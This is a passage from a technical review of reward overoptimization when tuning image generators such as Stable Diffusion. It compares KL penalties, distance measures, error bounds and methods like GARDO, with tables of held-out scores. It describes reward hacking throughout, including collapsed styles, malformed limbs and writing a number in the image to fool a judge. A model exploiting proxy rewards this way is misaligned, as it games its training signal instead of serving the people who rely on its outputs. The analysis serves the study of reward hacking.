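| | DAG-DB, an earlier GFlowNet method | 7.73 | 595 |
| | Gradient-informed GFlowNet | 7.90 | 317 |
| | DRaFT-LV | 10.21 | 1,854 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Base model | 5.99 | 212 |
| | Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 465 |
| | VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 375 |
| | DRaFT | 9.54 | 1,518 |
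| | ReFL | 10.00 | 1,338 |

The gradient-informed GFlowNet and DDPO ended at almost the same distance, but the GFlowNet's gain in reward was more than twice as large. DAG-DB reached slightly lower reward than the gradient-informed GFlowNet at a much greater distance. DRaFT and ReFL are harder to compare from their final models, because they gained so much more reward. Liu, Xiao and colleagues note that aesthetic scores near 9 usually mean a model has completely lost what the base model had learned. Their curves show that the new methods stay closer to the base model at equal aesthetic score, so DRaFT and ReFL would still be farther from it if they were stopped early.

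The advantage is much smaller for other rewards. On HPSv2, VGG-Flow and ReFL finished with almost the same reward, and their FIDs were 1,161 and 1,195. On PickScore, their rewards were also nearly equal, but ReFL was closer to the base model, with an FID of 997 against 1,058 for VGG-Flow. VGG-Flow's images were still more varied. These results cover only the final checkpoints, but they suggest that a curve for the aesthetic score, from models trained on simple animal prompts, is weak evidence about how a method behaves on other rewards.

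When VGG-Flow was trained on the aesthetic score, a weaker penalty also left the model farther from the base at the same reward, though it hardly changed the trade-off between reward and variety. The choice of axis can affect how methods compare. In *Reward Score Matching*, the original VGG-Flow has a slightly better curve than the paper's simplified method when reward is plotted against "transition drift", but the simplified method does no worse when reward is plotted against DreamSim variety.

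These curves can't show where overoptimization occurs, because they plot only the reward used in training. Dai, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) add a held-out measure in *VARD*. Their method trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partly denoised image, and uses that prediction to guide every denoising step. They tuned Stable Diffusion separately on the aesthetic score, PickScore and ImageReward, saved checkpoints every 50 steps, and scored the images with HPSv2, which they didn't train on in these runs.

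Without a KL penalty, HPSv2 often fell sharply as the trained reward rose. The fall was worst when the trained reward was the aesthetic score, which ignores the prompt. With the penalty, HPSv2 stayed higher and the FID from the base model stayed lower as the reward increased. Dai and colleagues plot HPSv2 and FID separately against the trained reward, so their figures don't directly show HPSv2 at a given distance. Plotting HPSv2 against FID for the same checkpoints would show this.

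Their penalty is the squared difference between the next states that the two models sample. For a step with variance $\sigma_t^2$, the penalty's gradient equals $2\sigma_t^2$ times the gradient of that step's KL, so steps with little noise count for less than they do in the trajectory KL. Someone replotting the results against KL would have to compute the KL separately.

*PRDP* (2024) describes a similar experiment that varies the KL penalty. The researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score for 250 rounds of 512 images and checked two held-out scores, HPSv2 and PickScore. A stronger penalty preserved more of both. At a coefficient of 10, the aesthetic score was still well above the base model's, with no loss in how well the images matched their prompts. DDPO, trained without a penalty, overoptimized the reward.

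### Does a penalty do more than early stopping?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL but left the gold reward unchanged. The penalized run stopped moving away from the base model sooner, so stopping an unpenalized run at the same distance would have given equally good answers. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO runs suggest otherwise, since their penalty preserved image quality on GenEval and also on text rendering, where the reward was nearly the same.

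| Reward used in training | KL penalty | Trained reward | DeQA | ImageReward | UnifiedReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | | | 4.07 | 0.87 | 3.33 |
| GenEval | No | 0.95 | 2.77 | 0.44 | 2.94 |
| GenEval | Yes | 0.95 | 4.01 | 1.03 | 3.51 |
| Text rendering | No | 0.93 | 3.66 | 0.58 | 3.15 |
| Text rendering | Yes | 0.92 | 4.06 | 0.95 | 3.42 |
| PickScore | No | 23.41 | 4.16 | 1.24 | 3.57 |
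| PickScore | Yes | 23.31 | 4.22 | 1.28 | 3.66 |

For PickScore, the held-out scores of the penalized and unpenalized models barely differ, but the unpenalized model's images converged on a single style and were almost the same for every seed. A curve drawn with these held-out scores would not show that collapse, so the plot also needs a measure of variety.

The two findings can both be true because Gao and colleagues compare models at the same KL, while Liu and colleagues compare them at the same proxy reward. Suppose the gold curve has $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.3$, and a penalized and an unpenalized model reach the same proxy reward at 200 and 400 nats. Both are past the peak at 106 nats. The penalized model's gold gain is 2.9 and the unpenalized model's is 2.0, even though both lie on the same curve. If they had instead reached the same proxy reward before the peak, at 25 and 50 nats, the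 penalized model would have the lower gain, 2.6 compared with 2.9.

Early stopping also does more harm in the image experiments. In the language experiments, gold reward stands for everything people want, so giving up some proxy reward does no harm by itself. GenEval measures something users do want, such as the right number of giraffes. Stopping the unpenalized run early might have preserved its image quality, but more of its counts would have been wrong. A penalty that removes distance that isn't needed to earn the reward can preserve both image quality and correct counts.

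Liu and colleagues set the penalty to keep the KL small and nearly constant, but they don't report the KL for either run, so we can't tell whether the findings really conflict. One could test this by computing the trajectory KL at many checkpoints of both runs, with the same sampler, and plotting the held-out scores against it. If the two runs fall on one curve, the result of Gao and colleagues also holds for images, and the penalty helps by increasing the reward gained per nat. If the penalized run has better images at the same KL, the penalty also changes the direction in which the model moves, and a single curve of quality against KL can't describe both runs.

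Liu and colleagues trained on prompts written for GenEval or text rendering but measured image quality on DrawBench. Gaining reward requires some distance from the base model on the training prompts, but none on the unrelated DrawBench prompts. KL on the DrawBench prompts should therefore be measured separately and compared with the held-out scores for the same images.

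## When distance accompanies reward hacking and when it accompanies improvement

A curve of quality against distance needs a held-out measure at many checkpoints. Researchers who have only the distance and the proxy reward sometimes infer reward hacking from a large distance alone. That inference rests on four premises:

1. The proxy reward is reliable on images like the base model's.
2. Tuning moves the model away from such images.
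3. The proxy becomes less reliable as images become less like the base model's.
4. Training makes images that the proxy overrates more common.

If all four hold, a model far from the base has probably earned much of its reward from the proxy's errors.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which reward hacking accompanies distance from ordinary driving. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is short commutes. Under ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a sensible proxy. A controller trained on it learned to block the on-ramps with its cars, which sped up highway traffic but left the drivers behind the blockage waiting indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever block on-ramps, so ordinary driving had not revealed this flaw in the proxy.

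Laidlaw and colleagues define a proxy as a score that correlates with the true reward over the base model's behaviour. Under their definition, reward hacking occurs when a model optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base model. A tuned model that improves less than it could have is therefore not reward hacking. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition for image generators.

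Tuning certainly moves the model, since any gain in reward requires some distance. The other three premises are less secure for image generators.

### Reliability near the base model

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 image pairs to test whether rewards detect defects that generators actually produce. They tried HPSv2, ImageReward, the aesthetic score, five other existing scores and their own ArtifactReward.

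| Score | Clean image higher | Tie | Defective image higher | Accuracy, counting a tie as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA (image quality) | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |
| DeQA (image quality) | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| ORM (match to the prompt) | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO (object detection) | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward (quality and match) | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

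The eight existing scores range from 39% to 68%, with ImageReward the highest. ArtifactReward is the probability that a vision-language model answers "no" when asked whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Hong and colleagues optimised the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images, so its 80% may be optimistic for other kinds of image.

A proxy can fail this test and still correlate with quality overall. If it scores every landscape above every picture of a hand, and the landscapes are better, the correlation across prompts is high even if the proxy ranks the pictures of hands at random. But methods such as Flow-GRPO compare each image only with others for the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt is what matters for training.

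The base model's images may differ from those used to train the reward model. In that case, moving away from the base model could bring the images closer to the ones the reward model judges accurately. Distance from the base model is therefore only an indirect measure of distance from the images on which the reward model is reliable.

### How far the average error can rise

Let $e(x)$ be an image's proxy reward minus its true quality, with both on the same scale. If all the errors lie in an interval of width $B$, then

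$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[e]\big|\;\le\;B\,V\;\le\;B\sqrt{\tfrac12\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{tuned}\,\|\,\text{base})}.$$

$V$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give to the same set of images. It equals the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into the other, and each unit moved changes the average error by at most $B$. The second step is Pinsker's inequality.

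With $B=0.5$, the average error can change by at most 0.05 when the output KL is 0.02 nats, and by at most 0.25 when it is 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the limit is 0.5, the full width of the interval, so the bound is uninformative. A sharper inequality, $V\le\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$, helps little because it still allows a change of 93% of the width at 2 nats and 99.7% at 5 nats.

A small output KL therefore guarantees that the proxy's average error has hardly changed. A small trajectory KL does too, because the output KL can't exceed it. But a large KL doesn't show that the error has grown. In the earlier example, slightly shifting every latent value produces a KL of about 82 nats, yet the proxy's scores may be just as accurate for the shifted images as before.

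Even at small distances, the bound may not guarantee a real improvement. Pinsker's inequality also limits the gain of a proxy with range $R$ to $R\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, so the bound can do so only if $B$ is smaller than $R$. GenEval can pass a wrong image or fail a correct one, so its errors run from −1 to 1 and $B$ is twice $R$. The bound therefore can't show that any GenEval gain is real.

The same inequality does directly limit how far true quality can fall. If true quality has a range of 1, an output KL of 0.02 nats can lower its average by at most 0.1, however bad the proxy is.

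### A bound that uses the correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that depends on how well the proxy tracks true reward. For finished images it reads

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\;\ge\;\frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right),\qquad \chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\text{tuned}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(x)}{p_{\text{base}}(x)}\right]-1 .$$

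Each $\Delta$ is the tuned model's average minus the base model's. The standard deviations $\sigma$ and the correlation $r$ come from the base model's images, so people could estimate $r$ by rating a sample of them.

To derive the bound, we measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the base model. The proxy is then $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder with variance 1 and no correlation with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the base model to the tuned one can't raise the remainder's average by more than $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Rearranging gives the bound.

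Suppose $r=0.8$ and the proxy has risen by 1.5 standard deviations. At $\chi^2=4$, true reward must have risen by at least 0.375 standard deviations. At $\chi^2=9$, the bound allows it to have fallen by up to 0.375 standard deviations. The extra distance removes the guarantee of improvement, but true reward may still have risen.

The $\chi^2$ divergence is much more sensitive to rare images than KL. If the base model produces some exploit once in a million images and the tuned model produces it once in a hundred, the KL is only about 0.08 nats, while $\chi^2$ is about 100. This makes $\chi^2$ attractive as a penalty, but it is nearly useless as an indicator for whole images, because the small latent shift above gives a value of about $10^{71}$. The bound also holds if $\chi^2$ covers only the features that determine the proxy and true quality, but nobody has a complete list of those features.

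The experiments cover simulated control tasks and a language model, not image generators. The language model experiment used a larger reward model's score in place of true reward. The base model scored 16.37, the model trained without a penalty 9.16, the best KL-penalised model 16.81 and the best $\chi^2$-penalised model 16.94. The difference between the two best scores is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

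In a simulation of insulin treatment, the result depended on what the penalty compared. Giving slightly less insulin at each decision eventually took glucose far outside the healthy range. Penalising the average KL per decision did not improve on the base policy, but penalising changes in the states and actions reached clearly did. In an image generator, the trajectory KL adds up the KL from each denoising step, so it would register small changes that accumulate, while a per-step average could make them look harmless.

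### Heavy-tailed errors

Without a limit on the size of the errors, a small KL no longer shows that a gain in the proxy is real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average proxy reward by any amount with a KL as close to zero as desired and no gain in true quality. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of one exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

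For example, suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ for every $t$ above 1, so that it averages 1.5. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion images. If the tuned model produces them once in a hundred images, the average error rises by 15 and the distance from the base model is 0.15 nats. If it instead produces errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 images, the average rises by the same 15, but the distance is only 0.0024 nats. Average quality barely changes because almost every image is still an ordinary image from the base model, and the whole gain in reward comes from error.

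A reward gain that is too large for the distance is therefore a warning in itself. If scores were roughly normal, a gain of three standard deviations would require a distance of 4.5 nats. A model that achieves this gain at 1 nat must be relying on a rare kind of high-scoring image, so its top-scoring images are worth inspecting.

The theorem's extreme case can't occur with bounded rewards such as GenEval and text rendering, which both lie between 0 and 1. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in language reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 generated responses were close to normally distributed. A search for adversarial text found an input that would raise the average score by only about 0.02 if a model produced it 1% of the time, at a KL divergence of 13 nats. They didn't test image rewards. They also note that the low-KL exploits are only one family of high-scoring models,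 so ordinary training may not produce them.

### Rewarded flaws and ignored flaws

Light-tailed errors can still cause overoptimization if their size depends on true quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a proxy that is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. True quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the proxy adds noise with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2 to outputs within one standard deviation of the average. Outputs that score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74, but those that score above 3 average only 0.34, because most of them are middling outputs with large positive errors.

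Training can also damage images in ways that the proxy doesn't reward. Hong and colleagues trained two sizes of Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator that builds an image token by token, on HPSv2, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPSv2 combined with Grounding DINO. Every reward produced structural artifacts, such as distorted tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. HPSv2 also led to oversaturated colours, while Grounding DINO and ORM, which reward matching the prompt, led to plainer scenes.

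Hong and colleagues call all of this reward hacking, but their image pairs suggest two causes. HPSv2 tends to reward vivid colour, so training on it increases saturation. Grounding DINO gave the clean and defective images the same score in 143 of 202 pairs. It usually neither rewards nor penalises malformed limbs, so such defects can build up as a side effect of other changes.

A distance penalty should work better against flaws that don't affect the reward than against flaws that raise it. The penalty discourages any change that earns no reward, but a flaw that raises the reward persists if the gain exceeds the penalty. This fits the Flow-GRPO result in which a penalty preserved image quality without lowering the final GenEval score. It also suggests that a large distance may reflect careless training on an accurate but narrow reward.

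The larger Janus-Pro model's results meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, but the smaller model's don't. Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o rate images for WISE, a benchmark of prompts that require world knowledge. Training on HPSv2 lowered the larger model's realism score from 0.55 to 0.47 but raised the smaller one's from 0.36 to 0.45. The smaller model started from a much lower level, so it could improve overall despite its artifacts. Hong and colleagues didn't measure distance from the base model, so their results don't show whether artifacts become more common as that distance grows.

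### Penalising only the suspect images

If unreliable scores are confined to certain images, a penalty could target those and leave the rest free to change. He and colleagues built GARDO on this idea and tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. For each generated image, GARDO computes

$$U(x)=w_{\text{proxy}}(x)-\tfrac12\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x)+w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)\big),$$

where each $w$ is the share of other images in the batch that $x$ outscores on that reward. An image that beats 90% of the batch on the proxy, 30% on the aesthetic score and 40% on ImageReward has $U=0.55$. Only images with the highest values, about 10% of them, receive a KL penalty. That share grows when average disagreement in a batch exceeds its recent maximum and shrinks when it falls below its recent minimum.

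GARDO makes three other changes to ordinary training:

- The penalty measures distance from a moving reference. Training replaces the reference with the current model whenever the KL passes a threshold, or after 100 gradient steps.
- An image with an above-average reward counts for more if it differs from its nearest neighbour among the 24 images for the prompt. Below-average images get no such bonus, so strangeness alone earns nothing.
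- Training no longer divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group.

The table shows results after 2,000 training steps on GenEval. He et al. computed the last four columns on DrawBench prompts. HPSv3 is a newer human-preference model.

| Training | GenEval | HPSv3 | PickScore | ImageReward | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 22.40 | 0.83 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.95 | 6.73 | 21.92 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
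| KL penalty on every image | 0.81 | 10.17 | 22.50 | 0.97 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity bonus | 0.95 | 8.61 | 22.10 | 0.90 | 20.0 |
| GARDO | 0.95 | 9.27 | 22.34 | 0.95 | 25.0 |

Without a penalty, GenEval rose while every other score in the table fell. Dropping the division by the standard deviation hardly helped by itself, since HPSv3 was still 6.91. Penalising every image kept HPSv3 above the base model's level but left GenEval at 0.81. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and avoided most of the decline in the other scores, although HPSv3 and PickScore ended slightly below the base model's levels.

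GARDO's higher ImageReward score is weaker evidence, because GARDO used ImageReward to help choose which images to penalise. Its diversity score has a similar problem, because the same encoder, DINOv3, was used to compute both the bonus and the score.

On text rendering, the unpenalised model scored 0.93 with an HPSv3 preference score of 8.11, while GARDO scored 0.92 with 9.75. He et al. also added GARDO to DiffusionNFT, which trains on re-noised images. GenEval again reached 0.95, and HPSv3 rose to 12.17, well above the base model's score, but diversity fell sharply, from 21.8 to 14.6.

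These results suggest that the proxy's errors are concentrated in a minority of images instead of growing evenly with distance. But none of the runs in the tables penalised a random 10% of images, so a lighter penalty and a moving reference might explain much of the benefit instead.

A moving reference also removes the limit on how far the model can travel from the base. Zhu and colleagues show this for an idealised case. If training reaches the optimum of its KL-regularised objective before each reset, then after $K$ resets the model is

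$$p^{(K)}(x)\propto p_{\text{base}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{K\,r(x)}{\beta}\right).$$

Twenty resets have the same effect as dividing the penalty coefficient by 20. Resetting every 100 steps for 2,000 steps would give about 20 resets, but the formula is only a rough guide for GARDO because its penalty is partial. He and colleagues don't report the final distance from the original base model.

In Zhu and colleagues' own method, which uses a gradually updated reference, a large distance from the base model accompanied reward hacking. When they updated the reference quickly, the text-rendering reward rose faster, but the KL from the base model became large and unstable, and the images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds. When they updated it more slowly, the KL was more stable and the images kept their scenes.

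### Abilities the base model barely had

He and colleagues also trained models to draw between one and nine objects, then tested them on ten and eleven. The table gives the share of images with the right count.

| Training | One to nine objects | Ten objects | Eleven objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| KL penalty, coefficient 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
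| No penalty | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| GARDO | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.18 |

The base model almost never drew ten objects when asked, so GARDO's accuracy of 0.38 required an output KL of at least 1.1 nats on those prompts. The stronger uniform penalty held accuracy on ten objects to 0.09, which blocked most of an improvement that users would want. The weaker penalty lowered accuracy on the trained counts but barely changed it on ten and eleven.

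Training never rewarded images of ten or eleven objects, so these counts are a held-out test. They don't show whether the pictures stayed attractive, though. He et al. give no image-quality scores for the counting models, and their unpenalised GenEval model gained accuracy while its HPSv3 score collapsed. The same run can both improve and damage a model, and the model's distance from the base then includes both changes.

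### Distance at equal reward

Comparing models at the same proxy reward removes part of this ambiguity, because a higher reward can't justify any model's extra distance. In *Explore or Converge?*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods until the aesthetic score was close to 6, up from 5.51. One was their own, SGPO, which uses different rewards for the early, middle and late denoising steps. The FIDs they report appear to measure distance from the base model's images, since the base model's entry is blank.

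| Method | FID | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.916 | 0.280 |
| SGPO | 49.4 | 0.998 | 0.278 |
| B2Diff | 53.3 | 0.965 | 0.279 |
| DPOK | 63.3 | 0.793 | 0.271 |
| D3PO | 72.4 | 0.829 | 0.276 |
| DenseReward | 74.3 | 0.723 | 0.273 |
| DDPO | 95.2 | 0.897 | 0.266 |
| TDPO | 101.4 | 0.676 | 0.261 |

Models closer to the base generally had better held-out scores. The rank correlation between closeness and score was 0.75 for ImageReward and 0.86 for HPSv2. Passaro and colleagues' text-rendering runs with different penalty strengths show a similar pattern.

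DPOK is an exception, as it stayed much closer to the base model than DDPO did but had a lower ImageReward. The sample is also only seven methods, which differ in more than distance. SGPO's reward for the late steps penalises differences from a base image for the same prompt, so its FID is small partly by design. The aesthetic score doesn't depend on the prompt, so staying close to the base model is unusually valuable for keeping images on topic. The relation could be weaker for a reward that measures how well images match the prompt.

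Extra distance at equal reward is still a better warning than distance alone, though people may like some of the extra changes.

### Why another reward model cannot settle the question

Researchers can also score the images with reward models that training didn't use, but these scores often disagree. SGPO raised ImageReward and slightly lowered HPSv2. On GenEval, GARDO raised ImageReward and lowered HPSv3. Whether these models count as hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition depends on which score represents true reward.

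Agreement between scores isn't conclusive either, because they can miss the same flaws. DeQA, the quality score used to check the Flow-GRPO models, was higher for the clean image in only 51% of Hong and colleagues' pairs. A stable DeQA score is therefore weak evidence that hands and objects are intact. GARDO has the same weakness. If a flaw raises an image's rank equally on the proxy and on both auxiliary rewards, $U$ doesn't change and GARDO doesn't penalize the flaw.

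A specialised check can cover a known gap in the reward. When Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPSv2 training, GPT-4o's realism rating for the smaller Janus-Pro model rose from 0.45 to 0.58. Evaluation then needs a different check, because the model has been trained on this one.

Human judgements are necessary before calling a change reward hacking or improvement. Raters can compare base and tuned images for the same prompt and answer separate questions about the match to the prompt, visible defects and overall preference. A single preference vote could hide that tuning improved one quality and worsened another, such as when an image shows the correct number of animals but the animals are malformed.

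### Four cases and what to measure next

In the table, "near" and "far" are relative to other models with a similar proxy reward, where such a comparison exists. The examples rely mostly on automatic scores, so some of them might belong in another row if people judged the images.

| Distance | Held-out quality | Documented example | Next measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Up | Yan and colleagues' SGPO had the smallest FID of seven methods, and ImageReward rose from 0.916 to 0.998. HPSv2 fell slightly. | Find the prompts with the largest paired distances, in case a few changed badly. |
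| Near | Down | No clear measured case exists for image generators. DPOK is a mild one, with the third-smallest FID and a fall in ImageReward from 0.916 to 0.793. Writing the number in the picture to fool a judge probably belongs here too. | Look for a repeated trick in the top-scoring images, and count how often the base model produces it. |
| Far | Up | He and colleagues' model drew ten objects correctly in 38% of images, up from 1%, which requires at least 1.1 nats. Their tables don't cover the quality of these images. | Measure variety for each prompt, with a spectral distance or the average DreamSim distance between images. |
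| Far | Down | Zhu and colleagues' fast-moving reference led to a large KL and plain text on flat backgrounds. | Compare the proxy scores of damaged and intact tuned images for the same prompt. Higher scores for the damaged ones indicate a rewarded flaw, and equal scores an ignored one. |
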